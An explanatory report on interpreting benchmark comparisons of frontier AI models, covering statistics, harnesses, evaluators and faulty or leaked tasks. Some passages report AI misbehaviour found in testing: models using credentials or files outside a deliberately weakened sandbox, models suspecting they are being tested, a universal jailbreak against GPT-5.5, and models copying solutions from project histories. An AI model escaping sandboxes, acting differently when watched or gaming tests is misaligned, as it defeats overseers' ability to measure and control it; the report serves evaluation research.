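# Comparing Similar Frontier AI Models and Interpreting the Results

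## What a test score says about a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies, governments and independent groups compare frontier models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone who buys, regulates or restricts these models relies on such comparisons. The comparisons have become harder to interpret because competing companies now release models at almost the same time, and their scores often differ by only a few points.

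November 2026 is a fair example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the release of both models on 9 November. A day later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google was opening its new model to developers, businesses and consumers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which were released on 17 November according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). In the week of Anthropic's release, the trade news site PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. This composite index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

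The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has changed often for more than two years. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The count runs to about the end of June 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the analysis as new on 8 July. Most public consultations last longer than seven weeks, so a briefing about "the leading model" may well be out of date before anyone acts on it. However, a model takes the lead as soon as its estimate is the highest, even if the margin is smaller than the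 uncertainty in the estimates, so some of the 17 changes may not reflect a real difference between two models.

### One test run from start to finish

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) includes a test in which the company asked the model to cut loading times across every page of a web app. Such a task consists of an instruction, the files to work on and a rule for what counts as success.

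Tasks vary enormously in size. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with the nonprofit evaluator METR, models may work for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Other benchmarks consist of short questions with one right answer. Tasks of any size lose value once they leak into training data, because a model can then score well by recall. Some testers therefore keep part of their tasks private.

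A model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text. To change a website, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness passes the instruction to the model, the model writes a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the work is finished or reaches a set limit. A harness that keeps better notes or has a better file search tool can raise the score of an unchanged model.

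Models process text in word fragments called tokens. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may read and produce on a task, and so how much computing it uses. A larger budget gives the model more room to plan, check and retry. Developers also sell the same model at several effort settings; TecAdmin (2026) lists five for GPT-6.2 Astra, from low to max. A score is therefore hard to interpret if it is reported without the setting used.

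OpenAI's launch claims show how much a test's budget can matter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Both models have the same list price, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million produced, so the twentyfold difference in cost presumably comes from how many tokens each model used. The 5.5-point gap is therefore between models run at very different costs, and it could be larger or smaller at equal cost.

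A model given the same task twice will often take a different route, so testers let it try repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on the website task in 39 of 40 attempts, a pass rate of 97.5%. Here, the pass rate is the share of attempts at one task that succeed. Readers easily confuse it with the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes, which is also called a pass rate. A model with a 97.5% pass rate on one website task might fail on most other websites.

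A model's score also depends on how the tester combines repeated attempts at a task. A model that has a one-in-four chance of solving each task and gets four independent attempts at each will score about 25% if the tester averages the attempts. Its expected score is 68% if the tester counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds.

A program can grade some tasks by checking the output, but open-ended work is harder to grade. On the website task, an older model, Claude Opus 5, made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved. A grader who only timed the pages would have missed that change. Artificial Analysis (2026) grades AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects with thousands of source files, using both a rubric (a list of points to award) and side-by-side comparisons of two models' work. Another method uses no fixed tasks and has people vote for one of two anonymous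 answers to the same request. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) notes that these votes favour answers people like, which are not always correct.

Finally, the tester averages the results. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark contains 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The gap is 8.3 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10.2%, and a reader who sees only the relative figure may mistake it for a gap of ten points.

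Any such average depends partly on luck in which tasks the testers chose and how the attempts went. A confidence interval estimates the effect of that luck by giving a range, calculated so that if the test were repeated many times, the range would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. With 1,829 tasks, a standard calculation gives Mythos 5.2 a range of about 1.4 points either side of its score. With 39 successes in 40 attempts, the range runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

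Composite indexes have the same kind of uncertainty. In one table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38, and GPT-5.2 scores 152.03, with a range from 148.95 to 156.95. The ranges overlap over most of their length, so the order of the two models is in doubt. Overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, though. A paired comparison, which compares two models' results on each task in a shared set, can find a difference that isn't apparent from their separate ranges.

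Whether a gap of a few points between models is meaningful depends partly on how many tasks the benchmark has. Four points is fewer than two tasks on a 40-task benchmark, but 73 tasks on CVE Rediscovery. TechCentral's advice to treat leading models within a few points of one another as a statistical tie is therefore too crude as a general rule, though it is sensible for someone choosing an email assistant. Even a narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance, and the score may still be wrong because of leaked questions, a poor harness or a faulty grader.

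Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index for this reason, and gave more weight to tasks that it keeps private. The change was probably overdue, since the company had held back updates to keep the index stable through a run of major releases. Index scores from before and after such a revision come from different tests, even though the index keeps the same name.

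### Four things a score can be mistaken for

Even a well-run test answers a narrow question, and people tend to read the answer as if it settled a wider one.

A model's best performance on a test depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw it out. Good tools, generous budgets and well-tested instructions all help. Best performance is usually the right thing to measure when assessing danger, because a determined attacker will make the same effort. This is why Anthropic switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards for CVE Rediscovery. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a model with the ability may still fail if the evaluator doesn't try hard enough to elicit it.

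Evaluators use separate tests for what a model can do and what it usually does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes tests of capability from tests that look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios, which is very weak evidence that the two models differ.

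None of these percentages applies to ordinary work, where few tasks call for an escape. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Researchers disagree on how serious this is. In NPR's report, Dan Selsam of OpenAI warns that testers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe someone is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, doubts that results generalize far beyond the test setting, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

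What users can get from a released model depends on its safeguards, measures such as trained refusals and request filters that stop it from giving dangerous help. For example, Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology).

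This arrangement complicates the Agents' Last Exam result. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's leaderboard ranking excludes nine tasks on which an older fallback model took over. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what the underlying model can do, but a score that includes the fallback model's answers is more useful to a customer who wants to know how well the product will perform.

A capability score doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work, so they need separate tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's refusals across all kinds of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version.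 The public therefore had an independent measurement of the model's cyber ability but had to rely on OpenAI's word about the strength of its safeguards.

Real-world harm or benefit is the furthest removed from a test score, and the evidence for it comes from counts of events outside the test. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. The timing suggests that AI now finds flaws at scale. But a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw before an attacker did, and Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and repair bugs. The count alone doesn't measure how many attacks the model prevented or made possible. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models and tools already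 available, also matters. A very capable model may add little risk if a near-equal is already on sale.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their models first and with the fullest access. They can switch safeguards off, and they choose which results to publish, usually in a document called a system card. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. But developers don't always leave out unfavorable results. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's own table has Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on the AutomationBench benchmark, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

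Two government bodies test models before release, AISI in Britain and CAISI (the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in the United States. CAISI was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. As of April 2026, both bodies tested models with the companies' consent, and Transformer stressed that companies had no obligation to act on the findings.

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Like AISI, METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing, and it has disclosed that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people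 at the companies. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and it discloses more than many evaluators do.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mainly compare models that customers can already use. They therefore depend less on a developer's goodwill, but their results tend to be published after the developer has decided to release the model.

Evaluators who test a model before its release often have too little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. A short test can miss an ability that a longer one would have found, so a reassuring result from a four-day evaluation deserves less weight than an alarming one.

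Anthropic has since tried giving evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access like that of employees. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. It may be hard to find an evaluator with both better access and greater independence.

### Three questions for any pair of scores

Is there a difference? A difference in what? And does it matter for the decision at hand?

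In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on that index each spanned about seven or eight points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that Astra was the more capable model. The breakdown by subject is more informative. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

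A ministry that wants help with old computer code would look at the software figures, then try both models on its own code, since a three-point gap may not hold on a different task. An official's decision about whether to restrict a model may instead depend on a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a rule or company policy requires stricter treatment. If both models are well above the threshold, the gap between them doesn't affect whether the stricter treatment applies. If the threshold falls between their scores, the government may treat the two companies differently because of a gap that chance could explain.

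## Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on one coding test: when two scores differ

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark that Toptal published in November 2026. Toptal sells the work of freelance engineers and other experts, and engineers from its network wrote the benchmark's 100 programming tasks. Seven frontier models attempted each task five times. Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared Opus 5.5 and Astra task by task, and their figures show that chance could easily explain the 3.6-point gap, although many leaderboards would rank Opus 5.5 first on the scores alone.

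### What the models had to do

Each task is a request for a change to a real software project, nearly always a public one. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the author's own solution, which the model can't see, adds or removes a median of 471 lines. The model works alone and offline for up to 1,000 steps.

The engineer who wrote a task also wrote its grader, a list of checks whose weights add up to 1. A run's score is the total weight of the checks it passes, so an incomplete change still earns partial credit. If a run fails a check the engineer marked as essential, its score is capped, for example at 0.60. A run that breaks a basic rule, such as the rule against editing the project's own tests, scores zero. A model's score on a task is the average of its five runs, and its score on the benchmark is the average over the tasks.

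Partial credit matters most for the weaker models. Pass/fail grading would have put the bottom four between 1% and 4%, since none of them earned full credit on more than 3.8% of its runs. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 40.0%, while the other three score between 32.2% and 33.5%.

All seven models ran in the same harness, with the same instructions, step limit and graders. But the harness gave each model the type of tools its developer trained it to use, so part of any gap between scores may come from the tools.

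Two other choices by Toptal could have affected the top two scores. First, Toptal discarded and reran any run that hit the step limit or the output limit, which removed 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and apparently none by Astra. If those 27 had been scored as zeros instead of being replaced by average Opus 5.5 runs, the model's score would have dropped by about 3.6 points, which is its whole lead. That is close to a worst case, since an unfinished change would often have earned some credit. Second, the engineers tried out their tasks on an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, and Toptal selected the final 100 for difficulty against current models. If Claude models share weaknesses, this may have put Opus 5.5 at a disadvantage. The confidence intervals don't account for either effect.

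Toptal also gains if AI developers accept the paper's argument that they need tests written by experts, and all seven of the paper's authors work at Toptal. Outsiders can check the grading on only 24 tasks, because Toptal keeps the other 76 private. But a company looking for an exciting headline would be unlikely to choose a tie for first place, and Vrdoljak and colleagues report more about their uncertainty than most benchmark builders do.

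### Why comparing task by task narrows the interval

Suppose Toptal had commissioned a different 100 tasks of the same kind. Both scores would have come out somewhat differently, and the standard error estimates by how much. If a model's scores on n tasks have a standard deviation of s (a measure of how widely they spread around their average), the standard error of the average is:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

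A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Vrdoljak and colleagues give Opus 5.5 an interval of ±4.7 points and Astra one of ±5.5, so the standard errors are about 2.4 and 2.8 points. Opus 5.5's range of 62.6% to 72.0% overlaps a good deal with Astra's range of 58.2% to 69.2%, so the ranges don't show whether one model is better than the other on this test.

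A paired comparison estimates the uncertainty of the difference between two models' scores. Statisticians have long used such comparisons, but AI developers mostly published scores without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted the standard methods to language models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which introduced the paper to a wider audience, asked whether a model with a higher score is more capable or just got lucky in the choice of questions.

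Miller's starting point is the variance of a difference between two averages, A and B. Variance is the square of the standard error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two models tend to do well on the same tasks. If Toptal had tested the models on two separate sets of tasks, the covariance would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be √(2.4² + 2.8²), or about 3.7 points. But both models attempted the same tasks, and their task scores have a correlation of 0.42. Multiplying the correlation by the two standard errors gives a covariance of about 2.8. Subtracting twice that from 2.4² + 2.8² before taking the square root reduces the standard error to about 2.8 points.

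The reason is fairly intuitive. An unusually hard task lowers both models' scores, but it has much less effect on the difference between them. Comparing the models task by task therefore removes the luck that they share. An evaluator with the task scores can skip the covariance and work directly from the differences. If d is the difference on one task and d̄ is the average difference, the paired standard error is:

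$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Here, pairing reduces the uncertainty by as much as adding about 70 tasks would have, and it requires no extra testing. The reduction would have been larger if the two models had scored similarly on more tasks. Their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six.

Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated the paired interval by a bootstrap. They drew 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and recorded the average difference between the models. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences ran from -1.4 to +9.7 points. The width of that interval also implies a standard error of about 2.8, so the two methods agree. The data are compatible with no difference between the models, since the interval includes zero, but also with a nine-point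 lead for Opus 5.5.

The significance test randomly swaps the two models' names on each task. If the models were interchangeable, these swaps wouldn't matter. In 20,000 rounds of swapping, a gap of at least 3.6 points in either direction appeared about 20% of the time, which is what p = 0.20 means. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.20 as a 20% chance that the models are equal.

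Counting tasks won leads to the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41, with six ties. Ninety-four coin tosses, one for each task that wasn't tied, would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

However, counting wins and averaging scores can lead to different conclusions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and lost on 32, a split that coin tosses would produce less than once in 500 tries. Yet its average score is only one point higher, because DeepSeek's model won by larger margins. Whether the two models differ therefore depends on whether we compare how often each one wins or their average scores.

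### Luck in the tasks and luck in the attempts

A model's score also varies from one attempt to the next. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, it varies because of random sampling of the model's words, the hardware and the test environment. Vrdoljak and colleagues measured this variation by scoring each of the five rounds of attempts separately. On the same 100 tasks, this gave intervals of only ±1.9 points for Opus 5.5 and ±1.5 for Astra.

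Combining the models' run-to-run intervals gives the 3.6-point gap an interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. This excludes zero, so Opus 5.5 is probably better on these particular 100 tasks and would probably win again if Toptal reran the test. But a buyer wants to know how the models compare on other tasks of the same kind, and for that the wider interval is the right one. Many leaderboards report only run-to-run intervals, which makes their rankings look more secure than they are.

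More attempts would therefore help very little. Even with unlimited reruns, the standard error of the difference would fall only from 2.8 to about 2.5 points, so Toptal would need more tasks to reduce it substantially.

The repeated attempts also show how consistent each model is. Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. If only the best of five attempts counted, Opus 5.5 would lead by 80.9% to 71.4%. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best one might prefer Opus 5.5, while a team that needs the first attempt to work might prefer Astra. Astra also took a median of 33 steps per run, compared with 160 for Opus 5.5.

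### Related tasks and many comparisons

So far we have treated every task as a separate draw from a large pool, but tasks often come in groups. Seventeen engineers wrote the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE. If one engineer likes a type of problem that suits Opus 5.5, we learn less from ten tasks by that engineer than from ten tasks by ten different engineers.

Miller's correction for such groups, or clusters, adds a term to the squared standard error:

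$$SE_{clustered} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i<j \,\in\, c} e_i\, e_j}$$

Here eᵢ is the score on task i minus the model's average score. The extra term multiplies these deviations for every pair of tasks within a cluster c and adds up the products. It is positive if scores in the same cluster tend to be above or below average together. To compare two models, the evaluator replaces each score with the difference between the models' scores on that task. Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated three clustered tests in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and found that the corrected standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the uncorrected ones. Miller found that the corrected errors were about three times as large on some real benchmarks.

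Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled individual tasks, so their interval doesn't account for clustering among tasks written by the same engineer. It is hard to say how much this matters. If the differences between Opus 5.5 and Astra on tasks by the same engineer had a correlation of just 0.1, and the 17 engineers had written about six tasks each, the standard error would rise from 2.8 to about 3.4 points.

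Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some pair will look different by chance. Seven models form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one pair would look significantly different at the usual 5% level. In practice the tests aren't independent, because each model appears in several pairs. This usually lowers the chance of a false difference but doesn't eliminate it. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, at least one of the six pairs looked different 19% of the time.

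The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false alarms in that simulation to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences, because it applies the full division only to the smallest p-value and is less strict with each larger one. Vrdoljak and colleagues used Holm's method to compare Opus 5.5 with the six other models. The comparison with Astra had the largest of the six p-values, which Holm's method leaves unchanged unless a smaller one has already been adjusted above it. The correction therefore did not cause the tie between the top two.

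Corrections do change other rankings. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions and found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction but only three did afterwards. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine older models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the overall scores. A paired analysis might have separated some of these neighbours, but nobody else can do one when developers publish only their averages.

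*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can sort out conflicting information from other agents. In the main comparison, ten models had up to 20 steps for each of 600 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 25.2%, but the results didn't reliably separate it from six other models, the lowest of which scored 19.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.7%, but it was allowed 40 steps. Opus 5 scored 27.0% with that limit.

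With 45 pairs of models, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00111. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna by 4.7 points with p = 0.00109, just meeting that threshold. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Terra by more, 5.2 points, but missed the threshold with p = 0.00152. This is presumably because two models from the same company tend to succeed on the same tasks, and a paired test can detect smaller gaps when they do.

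Lai and colleagues conclude from these tests that frontier models "perform very closely to one another". This seems too strong. Under Holm's method, the gap between Opus 5 and Terra would very probably have counted as significant, since the strictest thresholds would have applied to the many comparisons with the two weakest models. But the significance test treats the 600 tasks as independent, even though they come in sets of ten that share a workspace. Correcting for this clustering might well have made the gap less convincing.

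### How many tasks it would take

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of tasks needed for a paired comparison is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power, σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks, and δ is the true gap. A standard error of 2.8 points over 100 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. Toptal would need roughly 480 tasks to detect a true gap of 3.6 points.

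With 100 tasks, the chance of detecting such a gap was only about one in four, so Toptal's failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. The true gap would have to be about eight points for the chance of detecting it to reach 80%.

The figure of 480 assumes that the new tasks are of the same kind, have the same spread of differences, and are independent of one another, and that each model again attempts each task five times. It also assumes a single planned comparison. If Toptal applied a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs, it would need more than 900 tasks. The most doubtful assumption is that the true gap equals the observed one. Detecting a true gap half as large would take four times as many tasks, or about 1,900.

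The formula also assumes that average differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that methods based on this assumption work well with thousands of questions but are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred. The intervals for 100 tasks are probably best read as approximate, and the true uncertainty may be somewhat greater.

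### "No difference found" and "shown to be equal"

Vrdoljak and colleagues describe Opus 5.5 and Astra as "statistically tied". This means only that the test didn't find a difference between the two models, not that they are equally good. A small enough test would find no difference between any two models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether shrinking a model makes it worse, committed to this distinction before its experiment: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

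Showing that two models are equal requires an equivalence test. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks separately for each model whether the data rule out a lead larger than the margin. If each test uses a 5% level, the models count as equivalent when the entire 90% interval for their difference is inside the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) states this rule for paired data.

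The 90% interval for Opus 5.5's lead over Astra runs from about -1 to +8 points. If a lead of five points or more counts as meaningful, the test rules out a meaningful lead for Astra but not for Opus 5.5. It therefore shows neither that the models differ nor that they are equal to within that margin. Even if they were exactly equal, a test would need around 270 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within five points of each other.

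The same rule gives a different answer for the models at the bottom of the ranking. If a 95% interval is inside the margin, the narrower 90% interval is too, so the published figures are enough:

| Pair | Difference in points | 95% paired interval | Shown to differ? | Shown equal within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 | -1.4 to 9.7 | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.5 | 1.6 to 10.5 | Yes | No |
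| Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.0 | -2.2 to 3.5 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 | 0.3 | -3.4 to 3.8 | No | Yes |

Toptal's results thus support calling the lower models about equal, but not the top two. However, Vrdoljak and colleagues didn't choose a margin in advance, and choosing it afterwards is risky because the verdict can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, which compares ways of building a language model, found five of ten pairs equivalent under the strictest margin and all ten equivalent under a margin 50% larger.

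The margin for treating two scores as different should depend on the decision being made. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points within a group of eight models because that group is 30 to 48 points away from another group, which makes five points look trivial. This reasoning is sensible for that test, but it wouldn't apply to a government whose threshold falls between two models' scores.

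Equivalence tests can fail even when models seem close, which is a good sign that the tests are useful. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether cheaper models with extra software could match stronger ones at turning written rules into automated workflows. On 635 rules, GPT-5.3-chat with this software was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within five points. It was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only within seven points, so the paper describes that result as "near-parity" rather than a match.

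Harnesses with similar average scores can also produce very different scores for an individual model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding harnesses on a set of hard tasks. Averaged over seven models, no two harnesses differed detectably, and the 95% intervals excluded an average difference of more than five points. But for individual models, switching harnesses changed the score by between -14.4 and +8.9 points.

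Models that score about the same on one benchmark may score very differently on another. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks, Opus 5.5, Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash all score between 71.4% and 72.3%. That 0.9-point gap is about one task, and the uncertainty on each score may be as much as eight points either way. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores span 34.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 32.5% there, compared with about 72% on DeepSWE.

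Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that their tasks and partial credit reveal differences that DeepSWE misses. They may be right, but Toptal has an interest in that conclusion, and the two benchmarks also use different harnesses and scoring rules. Without a controlled comparison, it isn't clear which benchmark measures DeepSeek's model more accurately.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

Every method described so far assumes that the tasks measure what they are supposed to. In 2026 OpenAI published audits that found serious faults in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

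SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. The model has to fix a reported bug, and its fix must pass tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests failed any solution without a function called get_annotation, a name the model had no way of knowing. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

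The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 hardest problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Even so, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so a better model had very little room to score higher.

Models can also pass a faulty test by recalling a leaked answer, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best reported score over the previous six months.

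OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, but the audits cast as much doubt on its own past scores as on its rivals'.

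By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, which explains part of this. The rest presumably came from lucky guesses or access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

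Broken tasks can shrink or reverse the gap between two models' scores. Suppose two models solve 80% and 70% of sound tasks. If 30% of the benchmark is broken and both models fail all of it, they score 56% and 49%, and the ten-point gap shrinks to seven. If the weaker model instead passes a third of the broken tasks because their answers were in its training data, its score rises to 59%, above the stronger model's 56%.

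Pairing doesn't correct for remembered answers, because a remembered answer looks exactly like a real win on that task and reappears on every rerun. Adding more tasks from the same source narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Toptal designed ExpertCrowd-SWE with these failures in mind. Its engineers could not use any bug already fixed in public, and Toptal compared each task with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. The model cannot see the software's later history. Every grader must give the author's solution full marks and the unchanged software zero.

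A grader may still reject a good solution that its author didn't think of, which was the most common fault found in the SWE-bench Verified audit. Only 35 of the 100 tasks include an alternative correct solution that the grader must accept. On one task, about what happens when a user cancels a job, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the zeros to a rule that catches bad changes, and they may be right. But a single task can move a model's score by up to a point, and Toptal has not yet carried out its planned check of the graders by an independent judge.

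## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: how test conditions change a comparison

A comparison can mislead even when it uses enough sound tasks, because scores also depend on test conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% on the same tasks with another. Both results are in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the benchmark. The 37-point gap is about ten times Opus 5.5's lead over Astra on Toptal's coding test.

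### What the games ask of a model

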